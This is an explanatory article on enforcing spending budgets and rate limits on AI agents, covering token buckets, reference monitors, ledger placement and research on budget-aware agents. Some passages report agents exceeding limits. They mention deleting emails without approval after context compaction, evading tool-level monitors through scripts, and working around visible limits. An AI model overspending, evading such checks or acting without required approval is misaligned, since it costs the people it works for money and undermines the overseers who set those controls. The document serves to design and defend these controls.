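# Enforcing cumulative budgets and rate limits on autonomous AI agents

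## What it takes to enforce a limit on a total

An autonomous AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with little supervision between steps. It uses tools to search the web, run code, send messages or buy things, and most of these actions cost money or use up something scarce. People who deploy agents therefore set limits on single actions, such as the largest purchase an agent may make, and on running totals. Limits on totals are harder to enforce because an agent can exceed them through a series of actions that each comply with every rule about single actions.

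The model needs a harness, a program that calls it, executes the tool requests in its output and feeds back the results until the task ends. A run is one task from first model call to last, including its tool calls and any sub-agents. A budget is a ceiling on a total that accumulates over a run or a period. The total may be in dollars, calls, deletions or tokens, the units of text by which providers meter and bill language models. A rate limit is a ceiling on how much an agent may do per unit of time, and the allowance refills as time passes. A quota is a share of a resource that an operating system or service assigns to a user, process or group.

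Any of these limits can be hard or soft. A hard limit blocks further action, while a soft limit triggers a warning or slows or changes the action. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* documents both kinds for a gateway, a service outside the agent's program through which its requests must pass. By default, the gateway blocks requests once spending reaches the limit, but a customer can have it send them to a cheaper model instead. Whether hard or soft, a budget limits how much otherwise permitted work may run but does not authorise that work, a distinction made in *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents.

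### Six purchases of $90

Suppose a company sets three limits on a purchasing agent: at most $100 per purchase, at most $500 per day, and at most 20 paid API calls per minute (calls to another company's online service, such as a price database). On Monday the agent buys printer paper six times, at $90 a time. Each purchase is within the $100 limit, but together they come to $540, which exceeds the daily limit. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists a smaller version of this case, three $90 purchases against a $250 limit, among several types of violation by accumulation.

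No improvement to the per-purchase check would have caught this. The first and sixth requests are identical, each for $90 of the same paper from the same shop, so a check that receives only the current request must approve both or refuse both. Lowering the per-purchase limit to $10 doesn't help either, because the agent can still break the cap with 51 purchases instead of six.

Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, ran the comparison on a larger scale, with 500 financial requests that were each valid on their own. A checker without memory approved all 500. A second checker with the same scoring rules and access to the history let two run, began escalating after three actions and refused outright after eleven. The number it let run depends on the thresholds in Fernandez's protocol, but a memoryless checker that approves one such request has to approve every identical one, whatever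 its thresholds.

### The rule, and the memory it needs

Write *B* for the budget, *S* for the total already spent and *c* for the cost of the action the agent now proposes. The rule is:

> Allow the action only if *S* + *c* ≤ *B*. If it goes ahead, replace *S* with *S* + *c*.

If *S* starts at zero and no cost is negative, *S* can never exceed *B*, because *S* increases only after the comparison confirms that the new total is within *B*. On Monday, five $90 purchases bring *S* to $450. The sixth would bring it to $540, so the check blocks it and *S* stays at $450. A $50 purchase later in the day would still go through and bring the total to exactly $500.

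Enforcing this rule requires storing only the running total, *S*. The check can discard what the agent bought, from whom and in which order, because any purchases with the same total leave the agent the same amount to spend. Counted in cents, *S* has 50,001 possible values, so it fits in 16 bits. Enforcing a daily cap also requires storing the date.

So storage is no obstacle, but the rule works only under two conditions. First, *c* must be known before the action. A price tag provides it, but the cost of a model call of unknown length isn't known in advance, so a system may first have to set aside the most the call could cost (a reservation). Second, nothing else can happen between the comparison and the update. If two $90 purchases arrive together when *S* is $400, and the system checks both against that total before recording either, both pass and the total becomes $580.

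### Which rules a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out what can and cannot be achieved by mechanisms that follow a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break the policy. Such a mechanism has information about the steps so far, but not about what the program will do later or what it might have done in a different execution.

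An execution monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions. Whether an execution complies must depend on that execution alone. Once an execution has violated the policy, nothing that happens later in it can undo the violation. Every violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps. A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, which stipulates that some "bad thing" never happens.

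The rule "never exceed $500" qualifies because Monday's record is enough to judge whether the agent complied on Monday, the breach occurs at an identifiable step (the sixth purchase), and nothing the agent does afterwards changes the fact that the total reached $540.

When purchases can be refunded, the wording of a limit affects whether a monitor can enforce it. Suppose the company requires only that the day end at $500 or less, net of returns. A day that reaches $540 and drops to $450 after a refund satisfies that rule, although the part of the day before the refund does not. A monitor cannot enforce this rule exactly, because it would have to allow the sixth purchase, which brings the total to $540, without knowing whether a refund will follow. It can enforce the stricter rule that the total never exceeds $500 at any moment. This guarantees that the day ends within the limit, but it also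 blocks some days that would have ended within it anyway. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter policy always enforces the weaker one too, and that the extreme case is a policy that forbids everything.

Stopping a run also cannot force an agent to act. In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays a seller, and a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything other than serving the customer but cannot make the seller serve. Similarly, a budget can keep an agent from overspending on an order but cannot ensure that the agent completes it.

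A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties either, because it cannot prevent the step that would violate them. Schneider's example is a deadline in seconds, which a mechanism cannot enforce because it can halt a program but not the clock. The same problem arises when a purchasing agent signs up for a subscription that renews automatically. The renewal adds to the total without any action by the agent, so the monitor has to refuse the sign-up or count the future charges in advance.

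Schneider describes enforcing a policy with a small machine that runs alongside the program, with variables that hold its state and a rule for each step. If the rule permits the step, the state changes and the program proceeds; otherwise the program stops. The budget rule above is such a machine, with *S* as its only variable. Several machines can run side by side and together enforce all their policies. The purchasing agent's three limits can therefore be separate checks, provided that an action goes ahead only when all three accept it and that a refusal by one leaves the other counts unchanged.

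Recent work on agents keeps this design but lets the agent continue after a refused call. The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) holds a tool call while it computes the state that would result and checks that state against the policy. If the check fails, the monitor discards the projected state and returns an explanation to the agent, which can try something else. Schneider had already considered this option and found that a monitor able to either halt or notify a program can enforce the same set of policies as one that only halts it. A company can therefore refuse the sixth purchase without ending the run.

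### Token buckets and windows

The third limit, 20 calls a minute, needs a different kind of memory because old calls stop counting. Rate limits came to agents from networks and web services. According to a draft standard from the IETF, the body that sets internet protocols, rate limits are usually used to avoid overload, share computing resources fairly and support policies such as charging for use.

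The commonest method is the token bucket. Its "tokens" are permits to act and have nothing to do with the tokens of text in a model's bill, so "permits" is the safer word here. The bucket has a capacity *b* and refills at a steady rate *r*. When a request of size *c* arrives at time *t*, and the last update was at time *t*₀, the limiter first brings the level *L* up to date:

> *L* ← min(*b*, *L* + *r* × (*t* − *t*₀))

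If *L* ≥ *c*, the limiter passes the request and subtracts *c* from *L*. Otherwise, it refuses or delays the request and subtracts nothing. *A Single Rate Three Color Marker* (Heinanen and Guerin, 1999) specifies the same behaviour for network traffic. The bucket starts full, and a packet conforms only if the bucket holds enough permits for the whole packet.

The purchasing agent might have *b* = 20 and *r* = one permit every three seconds. At 9:00:00 the bucket is full, and the agent empties it by making 20 calls at once. A call at 9:00:02 fails because the bucket holds only two-thirds of a permit. A call at 9:00:03 passes because the bucket then holds one. After another 30 seconds without calls the level is 10, and after an hour without calls it is 20, because the bucket can't hold more. The limiter doesn't need a timer to add permits, since it can calculate the refill when the next request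 arrives. A variant called GCRA behaves identically and stores just one timestamp, as *There is an IETF draft that aims to standardize RateLimit header* (2026) explains.

The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* proves that a sender starting with a full bucket can use at most *b* + *rt* permits by time *t*, where *b* is the bucket's capacity and *r* is its refill rate. With a capacity of 20 and a refill of 20 a minute, an agent can therefore make up to 40 calls in the first minute, twice what most people would take "20 a minute" to mean. A company that wants no more than 20 calls in any minute has to choose smaller numbers, such as a capacity of 5 and a refill of 15 a minute. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the documentation for access to its Claude models, says that the company uses a token bucket and might enforce 60 requests per minute as one per second, which amounts to a very small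 bucket.

A fixed window is simpler because the limiter just counts calls and resets the count at the start of each minute. But a client can use the full limit in the last second of one window and again in the first second of the next. Appwrite's *firewall rate limit strategies* gives an example in which a limit of 100 requests a minute lets 200 through within a couple of seconds. Our agent could make 20 calls at 9:00:59 and 20 more at 9:01:00.

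Daily and monthly budgets usually have fixed windows too, so they allow the same double burst in spending. An agent capped at $500 per calendar day can spend $500 at 23:59 and another $500 at midnight.

Sliding windows address the problem at the edge between fixed windows. The exact version stores the time of every call and counts those in the past 60 seconds, which takes a lot of memory at high volumes. Another version uses less memory by keeping only two counts, for the current window and the previous one, and assuming that the earlier calls were evenly spaced. *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* (Desgats) describes its use at Cloudflare. Suppose the limit is 50 requests a minute, and there were 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. The past 60 seconds include three-quarters of the previous minute, so the estimate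 is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, which is under the limit. Across 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, the method wrongly allowed or limited 0.003%.

That is excellent for ordinary web traffic, but it is little evidence of how the limiter will perform for an agent whose calls come in clumps, because the limiter assumes an even pace. If the agent makes 20 calls in the last second of one minute and waits until second 58 of the next, the limiter counts those 20 calls as less than one and lets 19 more through.

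The worst cases for a limit of 20 calls a minute, with a bucket of capacity 20, come out as follows.

| Method | What the limiter stores | Most calls within 2 seconds | Most calls in under 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | One count and the window's start | 40 | 40 |
| Sliding window, exact | Up to 20 timestamps | 20 | 20 |
| Sliding window, two counts | Two counts and the window's start | 20 | 39 |
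| Token bucket | A level and a time, or one timestamp | 20 | 39 |

Only the exact log enforces the limit as most people would read it. The other methods have their own advantages, and a token bucket's is that it shortens lockouts. Let's Encrypt's *scaling rate limits* (2025) describes what happened when that organisation, which issues security certificates for websites, limited requests over windows that mostly spanned a week. Users could exhaust their allowance in moments by repeating one request, and were then locked out for days. For one of the limits, the engineers switched to a simple token bucket, which let users regain requests gradually and cut the wait to about 1.4 days.

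### Why a rate limit does not bound a total

In the bound *b* + *rt*, the second term grows for as long as the agent keeps running. At twenty calls a minute, an agent makes 28,800 calls a day. If each call costs five cents, it spends $1,440 a day without breaking its rate limit, and passes the $500 cap after 8 hours and 20 minutes. A rate limit alone therefore won't stop an agent stuck in a loop retrying a failed call if the retries stay within the limit.

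A budget is a token bucket with a refill rate of zero, so the bound is *b* over any length of time. A daily budget is a bucket that refills all at once at midnight.

A limit on a total also doesn't limit the rate of spending. Under the $500 cap, the agent could spend all the money in one second. Anthropic's Start tier, for example, allows 4,000 requests a minute to the newest models and $500 of spending a month. If each request cost one cent, a customer sending requests at the maximum rate would reach the monthly limit in twelve and a half minutes. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, recommends a cap on each call, a cap on the whole session and a separate cap on the number of turns, because none of the three implies the others.

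### The reference monitor

This arithmetic is easy, but a limit can still fail if an action never reaches the check or if the agent can alter the count. Computer security has had a standard for such mechanisms since *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which examined for the US Air Force how people with different clearances could share one computer when one of them might be hostile. The study proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs. It set three requirements for the mechanism that implements the monitor: the system must always invoke it, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two.

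Anderson checked a real system, the HIS 635 mainframe with its GCOS III operating system, against the list. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always in force. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and test teams had broken into it several times.

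For a budget, the first requirement means that every action that costs money must go through the check on the total. If the purchasing agent buys through a tool that checks the total, but also has a web browser and the company's card number, the cap covers only the purchases made through the tool. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that sits where the host machine exchanges data with the outside. The paper makes a related criticism of monitors placed where the harness dispatches tool calls, which is that they detect only the actions an agent declares. If the agent declares one action, "run this script", and the script makes 500 paid calls, such a monitor counts one action.

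Complete coverage is hard to achieve even when it is the goal. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system for agents with a checkpoint in its kernel, the core that controls everything else. An early version of the paper claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system went through a check. A rebuilt test listed 59 paths and found checks on 43 of them, and the author withdrew the claim. The paper's measurements still show full coverage of two interfaces, including the one for tools.

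Tamper-proofing means that the agent cannot write to *S*, reset it or start a fresh copy. Schneider sets the same condition for a monitor's variables, which the program under control must not be able to change. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study that compares agents with operating systems, rules out limits that exist only in the prompt because they fail this condition. A rule in the prompt reaches the model in the same input as the web pages and documents the agent reads, and text in those can override it. The study adds that moving the check outside the model is necessary but not sufficient, because the check must also cover every path.

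Budgets are well suited to the third requirement. A comparison and an addition take a few lines of code, which a person can read and test in full, and nobody can do that for a language model. The mechanism also includes the longer code that calculates how much of the budget each action uses, stores the total and recovers it after a crash.

### Five places for the count

One copy of the count has to be authoritative. This copy is the ledger, which records what the agent has spent, reserved and returned under a budget. Its location determines which actions it covers and who can alter it. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of budget overruns by agents, describes the trade-off between enforcing a cap at the provider and checking it inside the customer's program. The customer's code cannot bypass the provider's cap, but that cap cannot give each agent in a session its own budget or add up spending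 across several providers. A check inside the customer's program can distinguish between agents, but it offers weaker protection against that program's own faults.

There are five candidates:

- The agent itself, which reads its budget in its instructions and keeps track of what it has used.
- The harness, which already handles every model call and tool request that it executes.
- A gateway, the model provider or whoever pays the bill, all of them outside the agent's program.
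- The operating system, which can assign quotas to the agent's processes as it does to any others.
- The authority the agent holds, as when the company gives it a prepaid card with $500 on it in place of the company's own card.

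## The case for letting the agent keep its own budget

A gateway or a card issuer can record what an agent has spent, but neither has access to the agent's plan. Suppose the purchasing agent has spent $410 of its $500 budget by noon on Monday and still has to buy printer paper for $90 and a toner cartridge for $60. A check on the total approves whichever request comes first. If that is the paper, the total reaches $500, the check blocks the toner, and the office can't print without it. An agent that knows it has $90 left can buy the toner first, look for a smaller pack of paper, or warn someone at noon that the remaining items won't fit in the budget.

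The argument is that only the agent has information about what remains to be done, so only the agent can plan within a budget, drop steps of little value and warn early that the budget may run out. An outside cap can only interrupt the agent, and if it does so nine-tenths of the way through a long task, the company has paid for most of the work and may have no usable result.

### Telling the agent what it has left

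Agents without information about their budget use it poorly, even when it is generous. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested web-search agents that ran in the usual loop of reasoning, tool call and result. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent browsing to answer, raising the limit from 10 calls per tool to 100 increased Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy only from 10.3% to 12.6%. The agents tended to stop with most of their calls unused, because they had found a plausible answer or were stuck.

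The remedy was Budget Tracker, a small addition to the harness that requires no training. At the first turn, it gives the model a short guideline on how to use the tools when the budget is ample and when it is low. After each tool response, it adds a few lines listing the calls used and remaining for each tool, which the model reads before reasoning about the next step.

With 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised BrowseComp accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 9.7% to 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 12.2% to 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. An agent with the tracker and only 10 calls per tool reached 12.8%, about as accurate as an agent with 100 calls and no tracker, at 31.3% lower cost. But when both agents had 10 calls, the one with the tracker cost more, 6.8 cents a question against 5.2. Much of the benefit came from getting agents to use calls they would otherwise have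 left unused. That is useful planning, but it is little evidence that agents would keep to a tight limit. The experiment did not rely on them to do so, because the harness ended a run as soon as any tool's budget ran out.

*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents make different decisions when their budget changes. Every action in its 304 tasks has a price in abstract units, such as 18 for a local search, 70 for a wider web search and 260 for a "deep research" tool. In 115 of the tasks, the agent could find the answer only through deep research, and finding it cost about 322 units in total. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units for these tasks. If the budget had guided its choices, the agent should have started buying deep research at 370 units. It did so in none of the tasks at the lowest budget, one at the middle budget and three at the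 highest.

Another 72 tasks needed only searches that use few budget units, but all three models in this test used more units when given a larger budget. With a budget of 90 units, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 116 and Claude Sonnet averaged 122, both over the limit. With a budget of 480, Gemini's average rose to 248, and it ran unnecessary deep research in 19.4% of tasks. "Budget compliance is not budget conditioning," Wu and colleagues write. GPT-5.4 used few units largely because it gave up or answered early, which keeps an agent under its limit without any planning.

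The two studies are compatible. In BrowseComp the agent mainly had to decide when to stop searching, and a display of remaining calls helps with that. In EcoAgent-Bench it also had to judge whether an expensive tool was worth its price, which it can't tell from the balance alone.

### Simulating the rest of the plan

A balance also leaves the agent to work out what its remaining steps will cost. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, built a planner called INTENT that estimates this before each paid call:

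1. The agent proposes a call, and INTENT holds it.
2. INTENT runs the agent forward in simulation. A trained model invents the tools' responses and always gives the agent what it was looking for, so the result is the list of calls the agent currently intends to make.
3. A second trained model estimates, for each call on the list, the probability *p* that the real tool would satisfy the agent. If the agent retries until it succeeds, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost of the step is its price divided by *p*.
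4. INTENT adds up these costs and multiplies the sum by a risk factor, γ. The call goes ahead if the agent can afford it now and the adjusted sum is within the remaining budget. Otherwise INTENT returns the simulated plan and the probabilities to the agent, which has to think again.

Suppose the agent has 50 units left and intends to make two calls, priced at 10 and 20, with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The expected cost is 10/0.5 + 20/0.8 = 45, so with γ = 1 the first call goes ahead. If the first tool worked only a quarter of the time, the expected cost would be 65, and INTENT would reject the call even though it costs 10. The check from the previous section, which compares *S* + *c* with *B*, would approve it.

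The test used 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 units and 20 tools priced at random between 5 and 50. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent stayed within budget and the percentage it solved.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini, within budget | GPT-4.1 mini, solved | GPT-5 nano, within budget | GPT-5 nano, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about cost | 34.5 | 19.1 | 24.7 | 18.1 |
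| Prices and spending in the prompt | 67.2 | 30.9 | 87.6 | 48.5 |
| Search that abandons any path over budget | 100 | 44.9 | 100 | 57.2 |
| INTENT | 100 | 63.8 | 100 | 76.0 |

When a prompt was the only restraint, GPT-4.1 mini, an older small model, exceeded its budget in 32.8% of tasks. GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, did so in 12.4%. Current frontier models may well do better, but a hard limit allows no violations.

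The two methods that reached 100% compliance did so because code outside the model blocked calls that would have exceeded the budget, so planning added nothing to compliance. Planning did raise the share of tasks solved, by about 19 percentage points over the search that only abandoned paths over budget. The best enforced method from earlier work trailed INTENT by 11 points on GPT-4.1 mini and 18 on GPT-5 nano. The researchers' own simpler planner, which relies on a single random simulation of the remaining calls, came within 5 points of INTENT on both models. INTENT used 1.7 times as many tokens as the agent without cost information on GPT-4.1 mini and 2.4 times as many on GPT-5 nano, and the budget of 50 units did not include tokens.

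INTENT also lends some support to the claim that only the agent has the plan, because its forecast comes from running the agent itself and recording what it would do next.

### Training agents to stay within a budget

A third approach is to train the model to adapt to its budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and the University of Oxford, used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns high scores. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where agents write code to carry out requests in simulated apps, and on BabyAI, a simple grid world. The budgets limited steps, API calls or tokens, and at every turn the model received text stating its total and remaining budget.

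The researchers compared eleven training objectives. Two of them show what is at stake in the choice. Let *C* be what the agent spent, *B* its budget, and *R* the task score, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

Under Gate, the reward is *R* if *C* ≤ *B* and 0 otherwise. Gate-Neg is the same, except that the reward is −1 when *C* > *B*.

Under Gate, an agent that is about to fail loses nothing by overspending, because failing and overspending both score 0. Gate-Neg scores any overspending below failure within the budget. It generally produced the best compliance, but agents finished somewhat less work. Its rate of success within budget was on average 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for Gate. The researchers suggest that the penalty may make agents hesitant near the limit. A reward called Dual, which penalises both how often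 an agent overspends and by how much, had the smallest average gap, at 2.9 points.

Before this training, the larger model solved only 37% of AppWorld tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and it kept to its token budgets in fewer than half of its runs. Training on task success alone still left compliance weak. The better budget rewards improved both success and compliance, including at budgets not used in training and on a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. The agents also learned to economise on steps. One trained model averaged 1.87 API calls per step when it had 10 steps, and 1.53 when it had 32.

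Agents whose training runs were cut off at the budget fell an average of 7.6 points short of the best method, more than twice Gate's shortfall. Gate let runs continue past the limit and then scored them zero, which gave the model examples of overspending to learn from. This is practical in a simulator, where an overrun uses computing time but no purchases are real.

No reward produced perfect compliance at every budget in every setting. The models were small, and each had to be trained separately for its environment and the resource it budgeted, so larger models trained on many kinds of budget might do better.

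### How well agents forecast the cost of finishing

The case for the agent rests on its knowledge of what remains to be done. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, measured that knowledge in five models that were then at the frontier: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They used four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to targets, with a cap of 2,500 tokens.
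- Search-R1, which requires several linked searches, with a cap of 3,500 tokens.
- SWE-bench, in which agents fix reported faults in real software, with a cap of 160 turns.
- Warehouse, a simulation of 24 weeks of stock management built from company data, with budgets for money, time and storage space.

The researchers first recorded each agent working without a budget. For each turn, they then showed the same model the recording up to that point, along with a summary of what it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible. Because the summary supplied the running total, the test measures the model's ability to forecast its usage separately from its ability to track it.

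For tasks the agent went on to complete, a forecast range scored zero unless it contained *R*, the amount the agent actually used from that point on. A range that contained *R* scored 1 minus the ratio of its width to *R*, with a minimum of zero. If the agent went on to use 1,000 tokens, a forecast of 800 to 1,200 would score 0.6, and a forecast of 600 to 900 would score 0.

Task success was a poor guide to forecasting skill. On Search-R1, Opus completed the most tasks, 75.8%, but its predicted ranges contained the true cost only 23.1% of the time, against 36.5% for Sonnet. The correlation between task success and budget awareness was about 0.35, so each accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in the other. Lin and colleagues use this figure for the accuracy of the ranges in one passage and for predictions of whether the task was feasible in another, so it supports little more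 than calling the relationship weak. The best result for any model in any environment was Gemini's on Warehouse, where half of its ranges contained the true cost.

In all 20 pairings of model and environment, ranges that missed were also more often too low than too high, which raises the risk of overrunning the budget. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones. On runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after they had used 60% of the budget, and their predictions became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run. Early warning is supposed to be one of the main advantages of an agent's own tracking over an outside cap, but these agents mostly warned late.

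Warehouse also tested the agent's supposed advantage by comparing the models' forecasts with simple arithmetic, which assumed that the remaining turns would use as much on average as the turns so far. The models were usually better at forecasting storage space. For money, the arithmetic was often as good, and a harness can do it without calling the model.

Late warnings were still useful. Ending a run the first time the model declared the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. With training, a small Qwen model's accuracy at judging whether a Sokoban task was feasible rose from 25.5% to about 90%, but even after further training, the ranges it predicted for cost contained the true cost only 47% of the time.

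### A count kept in text

In the cases so far, the agent has received a correct balance from somewhere else. An agent that keeps its own ledger has to keep the running total in its context (the text the model reads at each turn) or in notes it writes, and both are fallible.

Long tasks exceed the maximum context length, so most harnesses use compaction, in which a model summarises the work so far and the summary replaces the original text. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tracked three rules against cheating that were given at the start of long programming tasks. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Later summaries draw on earlier ones, so a dropped rule does not return. GPT-5.3-Codex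 omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6.2% of users' statements about what to build, but 36.8% of their statements about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the prohibitions. A spending limit is a prohibition of this kind.

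When an agent's context is compacted into a summary, the summary may omit a rule, and the agent may then break it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to wait for the user's approval before deleting any. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. Across a larger set of tests, summaries retained 17% of such instructions on average.

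One of the nine rules tested in Chen's *Governance Decay* (2026) banned purchases above $100. Across seven models, violations of that rule rose by 43 percentage points after a single compaction, and the violation rate over all nine rules rose from zero to 30%. Chen forced the summaries to be short, which makes them more likely to lose rules, and two of the models hardly broke any. But the risk grows when a task needs several compactions, and in a separate test violations reached 78% after four rounds.

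These experiments concern fixed rules. A running total is more fragile because every purchase changes it, so even an accurate summary soon goes out of date. The evidence on running totals is thinner and consists mostly of examples rather than rates. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) describes an agent filling in expense forms that relied on an old reading of the form and entered a $180 hotel room a second time. In another case, the harness had removed older text to save space, including the line with the remaining balance, and the agent submitted the form with $195 unaccounted for. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) examined accounts that agents kept in their own memory files. The agents most often omitted transactions, but they also duplicated some and invented others, including a payment for a sandwich that nobody had mentioned.

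Omitting a purchase is more dangerous than recording it twice, because an omission can make the agent overspend. If the purchasing agent's notes leave out one of five $90 purchases, it calculates a total of $360 instead of $450. It then concludes that it can afford a sixth, which brings its actual spending to $540. A duplicate entry would instead make the agent stop early.

Outside text can also change the count. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, warns that stale or poisoned records can steer an agent long after the session in which it stored them. Letting an agent write its own ledger also violates Anderson's requirement that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, since the agent maintains the record meant to control it. The risk goes beyond honest error, because agents have sometimes worked around limits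 they could still see.

Partial remedies exist. Wang and colleagues had a separate program extract the user's constraints and attach them to each summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. Chen had the harness reinsert each rule word for word after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero. But in the email experiment, restating the instruction after compaction still left 13 out of 100 sessions with unapproved deletions, down from 30. A running total also has to be updated before each reinsertion, which the harness can do only if it keeps the count itself.

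### Planning without the guarantee

People who favour budget-aware agents can reasonably reply that awareness is for planning and need not guarantee that the agent stays within budget. Their own systems already work this way. In Budget Tracker, the harness supplies the figures and stops the run, and INTENT blocks any call that exceeds the remaining budget. The Agent Contracts framework counts in the harness and also uses budget prompts. Lamb and colleagues say that an external harness can enforce the budget, and ask only whether the agent can learn to allocate it.

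The case is strong on those terms. INTENT shows that an agent with a plan finishes considerably more tasks under the same hard limit, and the savings from early stopping show that even a flawed forecast can be worth acting on. For either benefit, the agent needs only to read the ledger's current figure and the prices of its possible next actions, not to own the ledger. In the office example, the agent can choose toner over paper at noon because it has a reliable figure for the remaining $90. If it buys the paper anyway, a check outside the agent still keeps the day's total within $500.

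## The case for counting in the program that runs the agent

The harness, the program that runs the agent, is the nearest place to put a check outside the agent. One reason to count there is that a company usually wants to limit the cost of a whole task. To buy Monday's supplies, the purchasing agent might plan with one provider's model, hand the price comparison to a sub-agent that uses another provider's model, and query a paid price database. Each provider charges a different API key (a credential that identifies the paying customer), and each charge may look normal. Only the harness, which made all the calls, can readily add up the charges and attribute the total to the task.

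Microsoft argues for counting in the harness, the program that runs the agent, when it presents TokenOps, its system for controlling what agents spend while they work. A monthly cap on a key limits the customer's loss, but the key's total doesn't show which run is wasting money, and a cap that blocks the key stops useful runs too. Microsoft's own comparison lists three gateways that stop requests in the call path, so it overstates its case when it says that a cap acts only after the overspending run has finished. Its point about scope is stronger, because a gateway that receives 200 requests under three keys can't group them as one run unless the harness labels them.

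The harness also has more ways to respond. A gateway can refuse a request or send it to a cheaper model, but the harness can change the work that leads to the next request. *FinOps for AI Agents* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), a talk about TokenOps, gives the example of a search tool that returns 20 passages when the model uses only the first five. Code wrapped around the tool can drop the other 15 before the model reads them, so the run continues at a lower cost. Someone still has to establish that the model doesn't need those 15 passages, and the talk offers no general method for doing so.

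### How TokenOps works

A developer wraps the functions through which the agent calls models and tools. Before each call, the wrapper checks how much the run has spent and allows, changes or refuses the call according to the policies. After the call, it records the actual cost in the ledger, along with which run, agent and step made the call. When one agent hands work to another, even on a different server, the run's identifier is passed along, so both agents' calls count against one budget. This works only if the agents share a ledger. In an early version, two agents kept separate counts, so each could spend the full budget.

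Microsoft derived the policies from a simple account of what a run costs:

> cost of a run = sum over all calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The number of calls is the number of sequential steps multiplied by the number of sub-agents working in parallel, so four sub-agents taking ten steps each make 40 calls. One of the ten policies caps the total, and the others limit what drives it up. For example, one policy halts a run after a set number of calls, and another limits how many calls can be in progress at once. A third inserts a correction when the agent keeps repeating an action and getting the same result, and halts the run if that doesn't help.

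All ten policies are ordinary code that reads the ledger and triggers a fixed action. Microsoft keeps models out of enforcement so that the agent doesn't decide whether to stop itself.

To test the order in which the policies act, Microsoft gave a research agent a search tool that returned garbled pages with the prices masked. The agent couldn't finish, so it kept searching. With a budget of $2, the sequence would be as follows:

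1. At about 80% of the budget, or $1.60, a policy switches the run to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer from what it has. It does this once per run.
2. When the most the next call could cost exceeds what is left, another policy shortens the call's permitted output. If 10 cents remain and the call could cost 25, the output has to shrink until the call fits. The policy can also halt the run at this point.
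3. When spending reaches $2, the ceiling halts the run. TokenOps then refuses every further call from that run until a human operator resumes it.

Halting comes last because stopping a legitimate run causes the kind of failure the controls are meant to prevent. Developers can also test their thresholds in a preview mode that records the actions the policies would have taken, without taking them.

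Microsoft ran 27 trials with Browser Use, whose agents operate a web browser, and MetaGPT, in which several agents work as a team. With the policies, the mean cost per run fell from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. Microsoft describes the cost as an average over completed runs, but the figures match total spending ($1.839 and $0.388) divided by all 27 trials.

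The completion figures are weaker evidence than they look, because an ungoverned run could complete its task and still fail this measure by exceeding a cap that nobody had given it. Some of the nine failures may therefore have been successful runs that cost more.

Still, halting alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, since cutting off an expensive run doesn't make it finish. Most of the eight extra completions probably came from the cheaper model, shorter outputs and other adjustments. The measure doesn't include correctness, and an agent told to answer from what it has may finish with a poor answer. A comparison with a plain halt at the same cap would show how much redirecting a run helps. Microsoft's written account has no such comparison, and the baseline for completion is uncertain because the talk gives it as simple throttling.

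### Dividing a budget among agents

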